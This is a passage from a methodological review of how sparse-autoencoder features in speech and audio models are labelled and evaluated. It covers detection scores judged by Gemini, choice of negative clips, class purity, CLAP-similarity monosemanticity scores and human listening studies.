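If the ratings had only two levels, these layer-20 scores would correspond to a gap between h and q of 84 percentage points for text features, 31 for audio features and 12 for mixed features. The audio labels are informative, but much less so than the text labels.

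An average of 0.653 could mean that nearly all audio labels are slightly informative, or that a third are excellent and the rest are useless. Publishing the distribution of scores would distinguish these cases.

The paper's individual example features are not typical. Of five audio examples, four have an AUROC of 1.00, including /k/ and "screaming, shouting, and heavy breathing". The fifth, laughter, has 0.75 for both AUROC and balanced accuracy. Gemini would get both scores if it detected laughter in half of the positives and none of the negatives. Since laughter is fairly easy to recognise, some of the lower-ranked clips may not contain any.

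Each test uses few clips, so the score for a single feature moves in coarse steps. The published figures are consistent with a test of six clips of one kind and four of the other. One wrong answer among the six would then lower balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.917, the score of the screaming feature. Pairing each clip of one kind with each of the other would give 24 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair would change AUROC by about 0.04.

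With so few examples, luck strongly affects a label's score. If the ratings of ten clips were random and had no ties, all the positives would rank first about once in 210 tries, so about three of 668 useless labels would score a perfect 1.00. The standard deviation of such scores would be about 0.2, so a score of 0.75 for a single feature is weak evidence that its label works. The averages over 668 features are much more reliable, with a standard error from chance of less than 0.01.

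Scores for single features are also unstable in text models. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples, consistent differences between features accounted for only 18 per cent of the variance in detection scores on one language model and 7 per cent on the other. They recommend repeating the evaluation on several independent draws before trusting any ranking of features. For audio, 50 positives and 50 negatives would reduce the standard deviation of a useless label's score from 0.2 to about 0.06.

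The held-out clips may also not be fully independent of the clips used for labelling. Koriagin and colleagues separate examples by rank and describe no rule for keeping neighbouring tokens apart. A one-second laugh covers 25 tokens, so several of a feature's 20 strongest positions could come from the same laugh. Two one-second clips centred on adjacent tokens share 96 per cent of their audio. If this happened often, the labels would be tested on nearly the same audio that Gemini had already been given. Holding back whole recordings, and preferably whole speakers, would prevent this overlap.

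### What a low audio score can mean

The label may be wrong, or the feature may respond to several things that no single sentence covers. The test should detect both problems, but a low score can have other causes.

The judge may be unable to hear the property. In *SonicBench* (2026), many audio-language models scored close to chance (50 per cent) when asked about basic properties such as pitch, loudness and duration. *RAIL* (2026) found that 18 of 26 models did better on listening tasks where knowledge of language helps than on tasks such as identifying phonemes or tracking rhythm. An earlier benchmark, *MMSU* (2025), also found that models struggled with fine acoustic detail that people hear easily. Gemini's perfect scores for /k/ and a few other sounds show that it can sometimes recognise a phone in these clips, but they don't show how often it can.

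The judge may also listen to the wrong part of the clip, since only the text examples have the active token marked. If /s/ makes up 5 per cent of all phones, the chance that a random one-second clip of 12 phones contains at least one /s/ is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. A judge that identified every phone correctly but ignored the timing would rate all the positives high, but also 46 per cent of the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.77 even if the label and the feature were both faultless.

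This makes the comparison with text less fair than it looks. Many of the text features respond to a single word or part of a word, which Gemini can check by reading the marked token. Removing the marks from the text examples would show how much of the gap between 0.921 and 0.653 comes from them.

Finally, weaker activations may differ from the strongest ones. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the detection method, found that weak activations in a language model tended to be less related to the feature's main meaning and harder to score. In CosyVoice3, this probably matters mainly for rare features, whose twentieth-strongest example could be fairly weak.

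Researchers could use phone alignments to separate these causes. They would cut one-second clips from aligned speech, some centred on /k/ and others on different phones, and give the judge the label "/k/" with the usual prompt. No feature is involved, and the label is known to be true of the positives, so the resulting AUROC measures only the judge. If it is 0.70, a real feature with the label "/k/" and a score of 0.65 has three-quarters of the margin over chance that a perfect /k/ feature would get. If it is 0.98, the judge's errors do not explain the score of 0.65. For laughter, the positives could be recorded laughs.

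If the judge does well on these known labels, two further tests would help. The first is to apply the original label to other strong activations, from recordings that Gemini did not use for labelling. The second is to write a new label from the feature's whole activation range and test it on fresh clips from that range.

| Likely cause of the low score | Judge given labels known to be true | Original label on other strong clips | New label on the whole range |
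|---|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot hear the property or find the moment | Low | Low | Low |
| The original label is wrong | High | Low | High |
| Weaker activations differ | High | High | Often low |
| The feature mixes several sounds at every strength | High | Low | Low |

Real results will be less clear-cut, and a feature whose weaker activations differ from its stronger ones may itself be polysemantic. For phone features, researchers can check the label without the judge by looking up which phone is at the centre of each held-out clip. If nine out of ten are /k/, the label "/k/" is good even if the judge scores only 0.65.

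The low mixed scores are especially hard to interpret. Koriagin and colleagues thought many mixed features looked polysemantic, but the judge also has to rate text and audio on one scale. If its ratings are confident for text but mostly 5 for audio, a positive clip can rank below a negative text for reasons unrelated to the label. Computing AUROC separately for text and audio would remove this problem.

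Diwan and colleagues' test of labels for Qwen3-TTS avoids the change in activation strength between labelling and testing clips. They sampled activating recordings at random from those where the feature was more than two standard deviations above its average nonzero activation, and contrast recordings from those where it was zero. They tested how well labels predicted held-out audio, whether the activating recordings had something in common, and whether relabelling gave a similar answer. The 684 features that passed their automatic checks covered groups of similar voices, speaking styles and recording conditions, which suit a test on whole utterances. A feature for a common phone would be difficult to test this way because nearly every utterance contains the phone, leaving few contrast recordings.

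### When the same model labels and judges

Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that, because Gemini both writes and scores the labels, its systematic mistakes would inflate the results.

For example, a feature might respond to "th" as in "thin", which sounds similar to /f/. If Gemini mistakes the sound for /f/, it will label the feature "/f/". When it judges the held-out clips of "th", it will make the same mistake and rate them highly. The AUROC could then be 1.00 even though the label is wrong. In that case, the score shows only that Gemini uses the label consistently.

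Using one model to both write and test the labels can also lower scores. If Gemini cannot distinguish a breathy voice from a normal one, it will probably write a vague label and then fail to tell the clips apart. So 0.653 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the quality of the labels.

A second judge would help if it made different mistakes. A specialised phone recogniser is a good choice for phone labels because it relies less on guessing from the surrounding words, and it would probably have caught the "th". Human listeners are the best check for voices and emotions, which phone recognisers ignore.

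Results from text suggest that changing the labelling model matters less than changing the examples. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote labels with two models while keeping the judge fixed. Lasting differences between features accounted for 75 and 85 per cent of the variance in detection scores on their two language models. But both labelling models could read the text well, whereas audio models differ in what they can hear. The experiment also did not vary the judge, so the choice of models could matter more for sound.

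### Choosing harder negatives

A label can also score well because the negatives are too easy. Koriagin and colleagues note that their negatives do not test whether a label distinguishes a feature from its close neighbours. A random clip usually differs from a positive one in many ways, including the speaker, the words and the loudness, and the label only has to capture one of them.

Suppose a feature responds to the syllable "ba", but its label is "a man is speaking" and all of its positive clips have male speakers. If half of the negative clips also have male speakers, a perfect judge would rate all the positives and half of the negatives high. The label's AUROC would then be 0.75, which is higher than the average for audio labels in CosyVoice3. If every negative came from the same men saying other syllables, the AUROC would be 0.5.

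Rare features make the problem worse. If a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 clips and its label fits those 10 and 10 others, half of the clips that fit the label do not activate the feature. Yet the AUROC on the full collection would be 0.9995, because the 10 errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 negatives. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for this weakness by doubling the number of inputs that a correct label covered. AUROC fell noticeably for only 59 per cent of the neurons and other units tested, while F1 fell for nearly all of them. Balanced accuracy had the same weakness as AUROC, and so did correlation when top activations made up half of the sample, as in the simulation test.

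F1 on a natural sample would be better, but for a rare feature this means judging thousands of clips. That is practical for phone labels, where an alignment supplies the answers, but takes a lot of compute when an audio-language model has to judge each clip. When judging that many clips is impractical, a workable alternative is to search for negatives that resemble the positives.

One way to find negatives, suggested by EleutherAI, is to take them from features whose decoder directions are close to the target's. Similar features often fire together, so some of these negatives may also activate the target. Researchers should run each candidate through the sparse autoencoder and keep it only if the target feature is inactive.

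For speech, aligned recordings with known speakers allow more controlled choices:

| Negative clips | Labels that will score poorly |
|---|---|
| Same speaker, different phone | Those that describe the voice, microphone or room |
| Same phone, different speaker | Those that name the phone when the feature needs something more specific |
| Same loudness, different phone and speaker | Those that only describe how loud the sound is |

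The search for negatives can itself reveal problems with a label. Suppose a feature labelled "/k/" also fires on most other phones from the same speaker. Few clips from that speaker will be available as negatives, which suggests that the feature responds to the voice. If instead the feature does not fire on most /k/ clips from other speakers, the label is too broad, and a competent judge will rate those negatives as highly as the positives.

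Choosing clips with matching loudness may pair an unusually loud /s/ with an unusually quiet vowel. Changing a recording's volume avoids this, but may also change the feature's activation, so researchers must run the model again on the adjusted clip. For the screaming feature, loud cheering or excited speech would make good negatives. If the label still scored near 1.00 against them, it would be capturing more than volume.

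It is best to report a separate score for each kind of negative. A feature that fires on only 12 per cent of /k/ sounds could score 0.95 against other phones from the same speaker and 0.5 against the /k/ sounds on which it does not fire. The average, 0.73, would hide that the label is right about the phone but leaves out some further condition.

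## Scoring monosemanticity with annotated classes and audio embeddings

Monosemanticity scores compare a feature's activations with annotated classes of recordings, or measure how similar the clips that activate it most strongly are to each other. Unlike detection tests, they do not need a label for the feature.

### Concentration and exclusivity

Class-based scores can measure either concentration or exclusivity. A class is concentrated if a single feature is enough to distinguish it from other recordings. A feature is exclusive if it fires on one class and little else. Monosemanticity means exclusivity, but most published audio scores measure concentration.

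Suppose a collection has 50 clips of laughter, 50 of barking dogs and 900 of neutral speech. Feature A fires on most of the laughter and most of the barking. Feature B fires only on laughter, but misses most of the laughter clips.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter clips that activate it | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Barking clips that activate it | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Speech clips that activate it | 0 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
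| AUROC, laughter against neutral speech | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| F1 for laughter, all clips | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Share of its active clips that are laughter | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Feature A is clearly polysemantic, yet it has the higher AUROC and F1. The AUROC is misleading because the comparison leaves out the barking. F1 includes it, but finding 45 laughs raises the score more than the barking lowers it.

Only the last row measures exclusivity. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a study of image models, calls this measure class purity. It is the share of a feature's activating samples that belong to the most common class among them. This is the precision used earlier for phones, except that the feature's activity determines the class. A weighted version counts each sample in proportion to how strongly it activates the feature.

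Purity and weighted purity can differ widely. If a feature fires at 5 on ten clips of laughter and at 0.5 on twelve clips of rain, its most common class is rain. Its purity is 12/22, or 0.55, but its weighted purity is 6/56, or 0.11, because the rain clips supply little of the total activation. A gap like this means the strong activations belong to a different class from the weak ones.

Purity, like phone precision, has to be compared with the base rate. In the example with features A and B, the base rate for neutral speech is 0.90.

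### Searching for a feature that matches a class

Aparin and colleagues looked for single features that matched the annotations in their 1,000-clip reference set. For every feature that fired on a class, they tried thresholds in steps of 0.1, from the feature's lowest activation to its highest, and computed F1 at each one. A feature passed if its F1 exceeded 0.5 at any threshold.

| Class | Layers with a matching feature |
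|---|---|
| Whispering | HuBERT 1–5 |
| Laughter | HuBERT 1–6; Whisper 1, 6 and 9 |
| Sighs and sneezes | Within layers 1–7 of both models |
| Animal sounds, breathing | None found reliably |

Their example for whispering, feature 6106 in HuBERT's layer 4, had an F1 of 0.6. That could mean that it fires on 60 per cent of the whispered clips and that 60 per cent of the clips it fires on are whispered. It could also mean that it fires on all the whispered clips, but that only 43 per cent of the clips it fires on are whispered.

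Choosing the best threshold also hides weak activations. A feature that fires at 4 on whispering and at 1 on rain would look exclusive to whispering at a threshold of 2, even though it responds to both.

The 0.5 cut-off is easier to pass for some classes than for others. If a class makes up more than a third of the clips, a feature that fires on every clip passes. For a rare class, a feature can pass by luck. If only five of the 1,000 clips were sneezes, a feature whose two strongest clips were both sneezes could reach an F1 of 0.57. This would happen by chance for about one random feature in 50,000, and each model has about 74,000 features. Luck probably doesn't explain matches that recur in several layers, but it could explain an isolated one.

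Aparin and colleagues concluded that animal sounds and breathing are probably spread over many features, but there are simpler explanations. "Animal sounds" is a broad class, and a feature that fired on every bird and nothing else would have an F1 of only 0.33 if birds made up a fifth of the animal clips. Their captioning pipeline labelled one feature "birds chirping". A good breathing feature could also fail because people breathe while they talk, so it would fire on many clips annotated only as speech, which would count as errors.

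### Predicting a class from one feature

Koriagin and colleagues ran what they call a monosemanticity test on CosyVoice3. They trained a logistic regression classifier on all 16,384 features to separate, for example, laughter from neutral speech. They then trained a new classifier on only the feature with the largest average weight. They took a high AUROC from this second classifier as a sign that one feature carried most of the information.

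The positive examples were 500 clips of laughter, 500 clips of each of four emotions, and recordings of eleven accents. The same 500 clips of neutral speech served as negatives throughout. The activations came from the last token of each clip.

| AUROC by layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter, one feature | 0.508 | 0.805 | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.695 | 0.831 |
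| Emotion, one feature (average) | 0.507 | 0.886 | 0.763 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.887 | 0.856 |
| Accent, one feature (average) | 0.510 | 0.762 | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Laughter, all features | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The score of 0.929 for laughter in layer 16 is good evidence of concentration. It is almost no evidence of exclusivity, because every negative clip was neutral speech. A feature that also fired on coughing, singing and barking would have had the same score.

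The feature may not even respond to laughter. The laughter came from the VocalSound collection and the neutral speech from Emilia, so a feature that detected a difference in microphones or background noise could also separate them. The emotion and accent tests have the same weakness, since their positives came from two other collections. Better negatives are already available in these collections, as VocalSound also contains coughs, sneezes and sighs, and the emotion collection includes neutral speech.

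The drop to 0.695 in layer 20 is just as hard to interpret. The AUROC there is 1.000 with all features, so the information is present. Koriagin and colleagues also found at least two laughter features in that layer, and raising the activation of one of them during speech generation increased the measured probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791.

There are several possible reasons for the low score. If two features both respond to laughter, the classifier can split the weight between them, so the feature with the largest weight may not be the best one on its own. The laugh may also have ended before the last token. Finally, a feature that fires only on laughter can still score poorly if it fires too rarely. If it were active on 39 per cent of the laughter clips and none of the speech clips, its AUROC would be 0.695.

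F1 scores for single features need a baseline too. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict when Whisper would mistake non-speech audio for speech. On WHAM, a collection of background noise, a classifier using one feature reached an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.82 using the whole dictionary. Whisper made the mistake on 51 per cent of the WHAM clips, so predicting a mistake every time would already give 0.68, and the 0.70 is weak evidence that the information is concentrated in one feature. On MUSAN, another collection, the F1 was 0.33 with one feature, and reaching 0.67 took 100 features.

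*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) uses a score called completeness to measure how concentrated the information about a voice property is in a few features. The study covers HuBERT, WavLM, the sound classifier AST and the music model MERT, using recordings of 20 professional singers. For each of 88 measured voice properties, such as pitch, it fits a linear regression that favours using few features. Completeness is near 1 if the prediction depends mostly on a few features and near 0 if it depends on all of them about equally.

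Completeness rose as the autoencoders became sparser, and it was higher than for the models' original activations. Prediction accuracy stayed about the same until sparsity became extreme. The paper notes that the rise in completeness is expected, because if accuracy holds while fewer features are active, each active feature must carry more of the information. Much of the gain therefore follows from the researchers' choice of sparsity.

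The framework behind this measure also defines a disentanglement score for each feature, which is high only if the feature helps predict a single property. That score would be a closer measure of monosemanticity, but the study reports only completeness and accuracy.

### Erasing a vowel

Another way to measure concentration is to remove features until a class is no longer recognisable. Aparin and colleagues tried this on the last layer of HuBERT, with recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. They ranked the features by how well each separated the letter "A" from the other vowels, then removed them starting with the best, retraining a classifier as they went.

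Removing 1,152 features, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, almost completely erased "A". The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27 per cent of the features had been removed, about 500 more than it took to erase "A". This is some evidence that different vowels depend on different features, though the gap is fairly narrow.

In the reverse experiment, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. The two results are compatible, because one feature may be enough to detect a vowel such as "A" while a thousand others still contain traces of it. One or two of HuBERT's original coordinates were also enough, so this result does not show an advantage for sparse features.

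The figure of 1,152 depends heavily on the classifier. Logistic regression gives every feature a weight, and many implementations penalise large weights (L2 regularisation). The main experiment used no penalty. With the standard penalty, erasing a vowel took only 160 to 400 features, or 3 to 6 per cent.

The penalty matters because a classifier needs large weights to use small differences in feature values. As a simplified example, suppose the only remaining sign of "A" is one feature whose value is 0.01 higher on "A" than on other vowels. To turn this into a difference of 1 in the classifier's output, the feature needs a weight of 100. The standard penalty is half the squared weight, or 5,000.

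The benefit of using the trace is far smaller than the penalty. A classifier that guesses at 50:50 has a loss of 0.69 per recording. If there were about 125 training recordings (five speakers, five vowels and five recordings of each), removing all of that loss would reduce the total by only 87. The penalised classifier would therefore leave the trace unused, and "A" would appear to be gone, even though a classifier with no penalty could still use the trace.

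Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without the penalty because it is the stricter test of whether information remains. They acknowledge that, with more features than training recordings, the classifier can fit the training labels in countless ways, and they observed poor convergence and numerical instability. Some of its failures may come from overfitting rather than missing information.

A vowel seems to depend on a few hundred features in the classifier with the penalty, but to be spread over more than a thousand in the one without it. Recordings of many more speakers, a range of penalties and a test on new speakers would make the comparison more reliable.

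Even a reliable count would not measure whether the features fire only on "A". The ranking favours features that distinguish "A" from most other vowels, but some of them may also fire on "I", since the names of both letters end with a glide towards "ee".

### Encoders, classes and reconstruction

The number of features needed for a class also varies between encoders. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues audited seven encoders with sparse autoencoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*. The evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight features on average in CLAP-HTSAT, while speech encoders spread it over broader and more polysemantic sets.

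This may partly reflect the choice of classes. CLAP learns from captions, which tend to name sounds such as barking or rain, so its features are likely to match classes like these. A Whisper feature that fires only on /s/ would be active in every class that contains speech. It would look polysemantic if the classes were sound events but monosemantic if they were phones, much like the sibilant feature whose classification changed with the list of classes.

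Batra and colleagues also trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict the activity of one layer from the layer before it. These predictions explained up to 99.8 per cent of the variance, yet they found no "class-monosemantic routing" in Whisper. The term presumably refers to connections between features that each belong to one class. Across all measured layer transitions, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was only 0.123.

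A correlation of 0.123 means that explained variance accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in monosemanticity. The correlation would be low anyway if nearly all the transitions had an explained variance close to 1, because there would be little variation to correlate. But other evidence also suggests that good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features.

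Batra and colleagues also found that when they corrupted the audio, Whisper's overall activity kept roughly the same direction, but the sparse features that mattered for classification stopped firing. A feature with high purity on clean studio recordings could therefore fail to fire on the same sounds in a noisy street.

### Change in accuracy as a measure of interpretability

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured interpretability by how much accuracy is lost after sparse coding. They studied four neural audio codecs, which compress sound into compact codes that many speech generators use. One classifier predicted a speaker's accent from the codec's own vector, averaged over the recording. Another predicted it from the sparse features of that vector. The score is the difference:

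ΔF1 = F1 with sparse features − F1 with the original vector

A value near or above zero counts as high interpretability. The codec DAC ranked first in 13 of 16 autoencoder settings for telling American from British accents.

This measure's main problem is that it rewards keeping information, whether or not the features mean anything. If the researchers left out the autoencoder and used the original vector twice, ΔF1 would be zero, better than every result at the strictest sparsity setting. Relaxing the sparsity also brought the scores closer to zero, although it makes each code harder to read.

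Wang and colleagues ran two further tests that are more informative. In one, the classifier received only a list of which features were active. In the other, it received the activation strengths sorted from highest to lowest, without the identities of the features. The table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, for four dictionary sizes at the strictest setting.

| Codec | Full sparse features | Which features are active | Sorted strengths only |
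|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | −15.6 to −20.4 | −19.2 to −45.1 | −19.6 to −25.8 |
| DAC | −3.4 to −9.5 | −9.8 to −12.0 | −3.3 to −5.1 |
| Mimi | −6.4 to −9.7 | −8.1 to −10.5 | −19.0 to −38.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | −4.5 to −6.3 | −6.8 to −7.2 | −23.6 to −29.4 |

For DAC, the sorted strengths did better than the full features at three of the four dictionary sizes, so a classifier could predict the accent without knowing which features had fired. It is hard to justify naming a feature "British accent" on that basis, so DAC's high ranking is poor evidence that its individual features are interpretable. In SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, which features are active matters much more, which is closer to what one would expect if particular features represented aspects of an accent.

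EnCodec's large losses may be due to its small number of active features. Wang and colleagues set this number to 5 per cent of the codec's vector length, which gives 7 for EnCodec and 52 for DAC and SpeechTokenizer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a lower-bitrate version of EnCodec had the same vector length and lost only 7 to 10 points. Aparin and colleagues had also tried EnCodec, but dropped it because their autoencoder ended up with about as many working features as the codec has dimensions.

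### A score from CLAP similarities

Where there are no annotated classes, researchers can measure how alike a feature's clips are. Faisal and colleagues did this for Qwen2-Audio. They took the four clips that ranked highest for each feature and the four that ranked lowest, and used CLAP to turn each clip into a vector. Four clips form six pairs, and each pair has a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The monosemanticity score is

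m = (E_H − E_L) / σ_pooled

σ_pooled = √((σ_H² + σ_L²) / 2)

E_H and E_L are the average similarities within the top and the bottom clips, and σ_H and σ_L are the standard deviations of the similarities within each set. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Two invented features show how the score behaves:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, top clips | 0.80 | 0.35 |
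| Average similarity, bottom clips | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Spread, top clips | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Spread, bottom clips | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Pooled spread | 0.079 | 0.02 |
| Score m | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The top clips of feature 1 are very similar. Those of feature 2 are only slightly more similar than its bottom clips, but all the pairs have nearly the same similarity, so the small gap is divided by an even smaller spread. Uniform similarities can therefore raise the score as much as very similar top clips can. Reporting the average similarities and the spreads separately would show which of the two produced a high score.

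Dividing by the spread does have the advantage of penalising a set of clips that falls into separate groups. If a feature's top clips are two barks and two trumpets, two of the six pairs might have a similarity of 0.9 and the other four 0.1. The average is 0.37, slightly above that of feature 2, but the spread is about 0.38, so with the bottom clips of feature 1 the score is only 0.6.

Faisal and colleagues' score also corrects for some differences between embedding models, because it stays the same if every similarity rises by a constant or is multiplied by the same factor. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* found that pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3. A score that simply averages similarities will therefore tend to be higher with CLIP, regardless of the features.

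### How far the CLAP-based scores can be trusted

Four clips give only six pairwise similarities, which is too few to estimate their spread well. Even if the six were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 30 per cent. The error is probably larger here because each clip appears in three of the six pairs.

This matters most when researchers report the highest score, as Faisal and colleagues do. Their usual settings give a dictionary of about 33,000 features. If the similarities were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate of the pooled spread among those features would, by chance, be about a quarter of the true value, making that feature's score nearly four times too high. A dictionary whose features all had a true score of 2.5 could then have a highest reported score above 9. However, a low spread estimate produces such a high score only if there is also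 a real gap. When Faisal and colleagues replaced the top clips with random ones, the reported score was only 2.13.

The highest score also can't be used to infer how a typical feature scores, since the median could be 6 or 0.5. Because features were chosen for labelling based on their scores, those whose spread was small by chance were more likely to be labelled. CLAP was also used to score the labels, so any weakness in CLAP could affect both the selection and the evaluation.

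The bottom clips are a further source of error. A sparse feature has zero activation on most clips, so the bottom four are chosen arbitrarily from many ties and could be the first four in the file list. If they happened to be recordings of similar speech, with an average similarity of 0.70 instead of 0.20, the score of feature 1 would fall from 7.6 to 1.3 even though the feature had not changed. Comparing the top clips with several hundred random clips on which the feature is inactive would be much more stable.

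The score also depends on what CLAP can distinguish. CLAP's training captions rarely mention phones, so two sentences by similar speakers probably get similar vectors whatever sounds they contain. Suppose any two speech clips have a similarity of about 0.6 and the bottom clips about 0.2. Every feature that fires on speech would then get a gap of about 0.4, whether it responds to /k/ alone or to /k/, /m/ and sighs.

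Properties of the recording can also raise the similarity. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) tested how well a linear map from the embeddings could predict reverberation time, a measure of how long sound lingers in a room. In every embedding model tested on speech, including two versions of CLAP, the map explained at least 87 per cent of the variance. Four unrelated sounds recorded in the same echoing hall could therefore have similar embeddings.

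The published values are also in doubt because of the apparent mistake in the paper's tables. Its ablation table gives these highest scores:

| Dictionary size, relative to the model's vector | Layer 5 | Layer 16 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.86 | 7.34 | 9.17 |
| 8 times | 7.01 | 7.85 | 9.31 |
| 16 times | 7.06 | 7.89 | 9.33 |

Someone may have copied the last column into the main results table, where the same values appear for layers 5, 16 and 26. If so, the correct scores at the usual dictionary size are 7.01, 7.85 and 9.31, and the gain from layer 5 to layer 26 is 2.3 instead of 0.16. The paper's claim that deeper layers have more monosemantic features depends on which table is right.

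The small rise with dictionary size is weak evidence in either case, because each step doubles the number of features. The highest of 66,000 scores will usually be above the highest of 33,000 from the same distribution.

### Similarity without an embedding model

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* proposes a score based on which sparse features are active on each input, so it needs neither annotated classes nor an embedding model. The similarity of two inputs is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If two frames have 50 active features each and share 20, their similarity is 20/80, or 0.25. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of inputs that activate it.

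In experiments on images, this score largely agreed with the embedding-based score when the embedding model was DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. The agreement was less consistent with CLIP.

The method could suit speech because it can compare single frames and does not need captions that mention phones. Each pair of frames would have to come from different recordings, since neighbouring frames are likely to share many active features. Using different speakers would be better still. If the frames came from one narrator, a feature that fired on both /k/ and /m/ could score well because the frames share features for that voice.

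Average similarities, like averaged spectrograms, can hide two separate groups of frames unless researchers sort the frames first. If half of a feature's frames are /k/ and half are laughter, with a similarity of 0.40 within each group and 0.05 between them, the feature scores about 0.23. A feature that responds to one loosely defined sound could easily score lower.

Averages of this kind also need a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of satellite and location data, points out that a feature firing equally everywhere still gets the average similarity of the whole sample. Only the part of a score above that average is informative about the feature.

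### Choosing a score

| Question | Suitable score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature respond to only one class? | Class purity at several activation strengths | Cover the other sounds in the collection and compare with the class's share |
| Is one feature enough to detect a class? | AUROC or F1 for that feature | Take negatives from the same collection and include similar sounds |
| How many features carry information about a class? | Accuracy as features are added or removed | Try several penalties and test on new speakers |
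| Are the feature's clips alike in a way nobody has annotated? | Average similarity, reported together with its spread | Check that the embedding distinguishes the sounds in question |

For phones, purity over aligned speech is better than CLAP, because the alignment distinguishes phones that CLAP probably confuses. CLAP is more reasonable for instruments and environmental sounds, since captions describe them. Voice quality is harder to score, because few collections annotate it and captions seldom mention it. An embedding model trained to compare voices might work better, but someone would first have to check that it distinguishes, say, a breathy voice from a creaky one.

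Features on which two scores disagree are often worth examining. A feature with high purity but a low AUROC probably responds to only part of a class, such as one kind of laugh. If purity is low but the clips are very similar, the annotations may split what the model treats as one sound, as when a feature fires on both whistling and birdsong. Listening to a dozen clips from across the feature's activation range would usually show whether that is the reason.

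## Running human listening studies

People can answer some questions about a feature that models cannot. When Gemini both writes and scores a label, a label based on a misidentified sound can still pass the test, and Koriagin and colleagues say their results need human evaluation for this reason. Captioning models also miss details that most people hear easily, such as the "ba" that was captioned "a man is speaking". People can also judge features that nobody has labelled, because they can often tell that several sounds belong together before they can name what the sounds share.

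Even if listeners cannot tell a feature's clips from other clips, the feature may respond consistently to something inaudible, such as a faint trace of audio compression.

### Four tasks for listeners

| Task | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write a label for a set of clips | What people notice in the clips without a suggestion from a model | Wording varies, so labels are hard to compare |
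| Rate a given label | Whether the label is true of the clips | Labels that are far too broad can get high ratings |
| Choose which clip belongs with a set | Whether the clips share something audible | The choice does not identify what they share |
| Mark when the sound occurs | Whether the feature fires on the labelled sound or on something near it | It is slow and needs precise timing |

Nobody seems to have published a marking study for sparse audio features, although it would be the most direct check on timing. Listeners should place the mark on a drawn waveform and replay it until they are satisfied. If they instead tapped a key while listening, a 200-millisecond reaction delay would put the mark ten frames late. The score also needs a chance baseline, because a random mark on a 2-second clip falls inside a 200-millisecond activation 10 per cent of the time.

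### The AR&D study

Faisal and colleagues combined free labelling with rating. They picked 50 named concepts at random, and expert annotators listened to the most representative clips for each. The experts wrote their own labels and rated from 0 to 5 how well the automatic names reflected the core acoustic properties. The researchers compared the experts' labels with the automatic names using CLAP and BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vectors in a language model. As a baseline, they ran the same naming pipeline on the model's raw activations.

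| | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating (0 to 5) | 2.13 ± 0.79 | 4.29 ± 0.81 |
| CLAP similarity to the experts' labels | 0.47 ± 0.41 | 0.84 ± 0.20 |
| BERTScore against the experts' labels | 0.23 ± 0.41 | 0.92 ± 0.11 |

The gap in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages differ by 2.16, and each has a standard error of about 0.11 if the ± values are standard deviations over 50 concepts.

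Bias is a bigger concern. Faisal and colleagues do not report how many experts took part, what expertise they had, how well they agreed, or whether they knew which labels came from the sparse features. They also do not say whether the experts wrote their own labels before reading the automatic ones. If the experts read the automatic labels first, the similarity scores partly measure how much those labels influenced them.

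The study also used only clips on which the named feature fired. A name that was far too broad could therefore get a high rating, and "a man is speaking" might well have scored 4 or 5 for the "ba" feature. The experts apparently heard the same clips the pipeline had used to write the names, so the study did not test the names on new sounds. The named features were those with the highest monosemanticity scores, not a random sample. The average of 4.29 is good evidence that the pipeline describes the top clips of these features much as an expert would, but weak evidence that the names predict when the features fire.

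Similarity scores between labels also depend on the measure. Wu and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of 120 neurons and compared them with the automatic ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.24 for labels chosen with CLAP and 0.72 for written summaries, but their BERTScores were close (0.42 and 0.46). Part of the gap in cosine similarity may come from the format, since a written summary resembles a person's description more than a short class name does.

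### Studies of music and speech features

In the music study where confidence ratings favoured Essentia over Gemini, Singh and colleagues gave each participant three clips and five candidate labels per feature, with space to add their own label. For each method, forty people judged labels for ten features each. This gives 400 judgements for 400 features, so apparently only one person judged each feature and agreement between listeners cannot be calculated. There was no "none of these" option, so listeners who thought all five labels were poor could only show this by reporting low confidence or using the free-text box. Confidence ratings, like CLAP similarity, may also favour plain labels.

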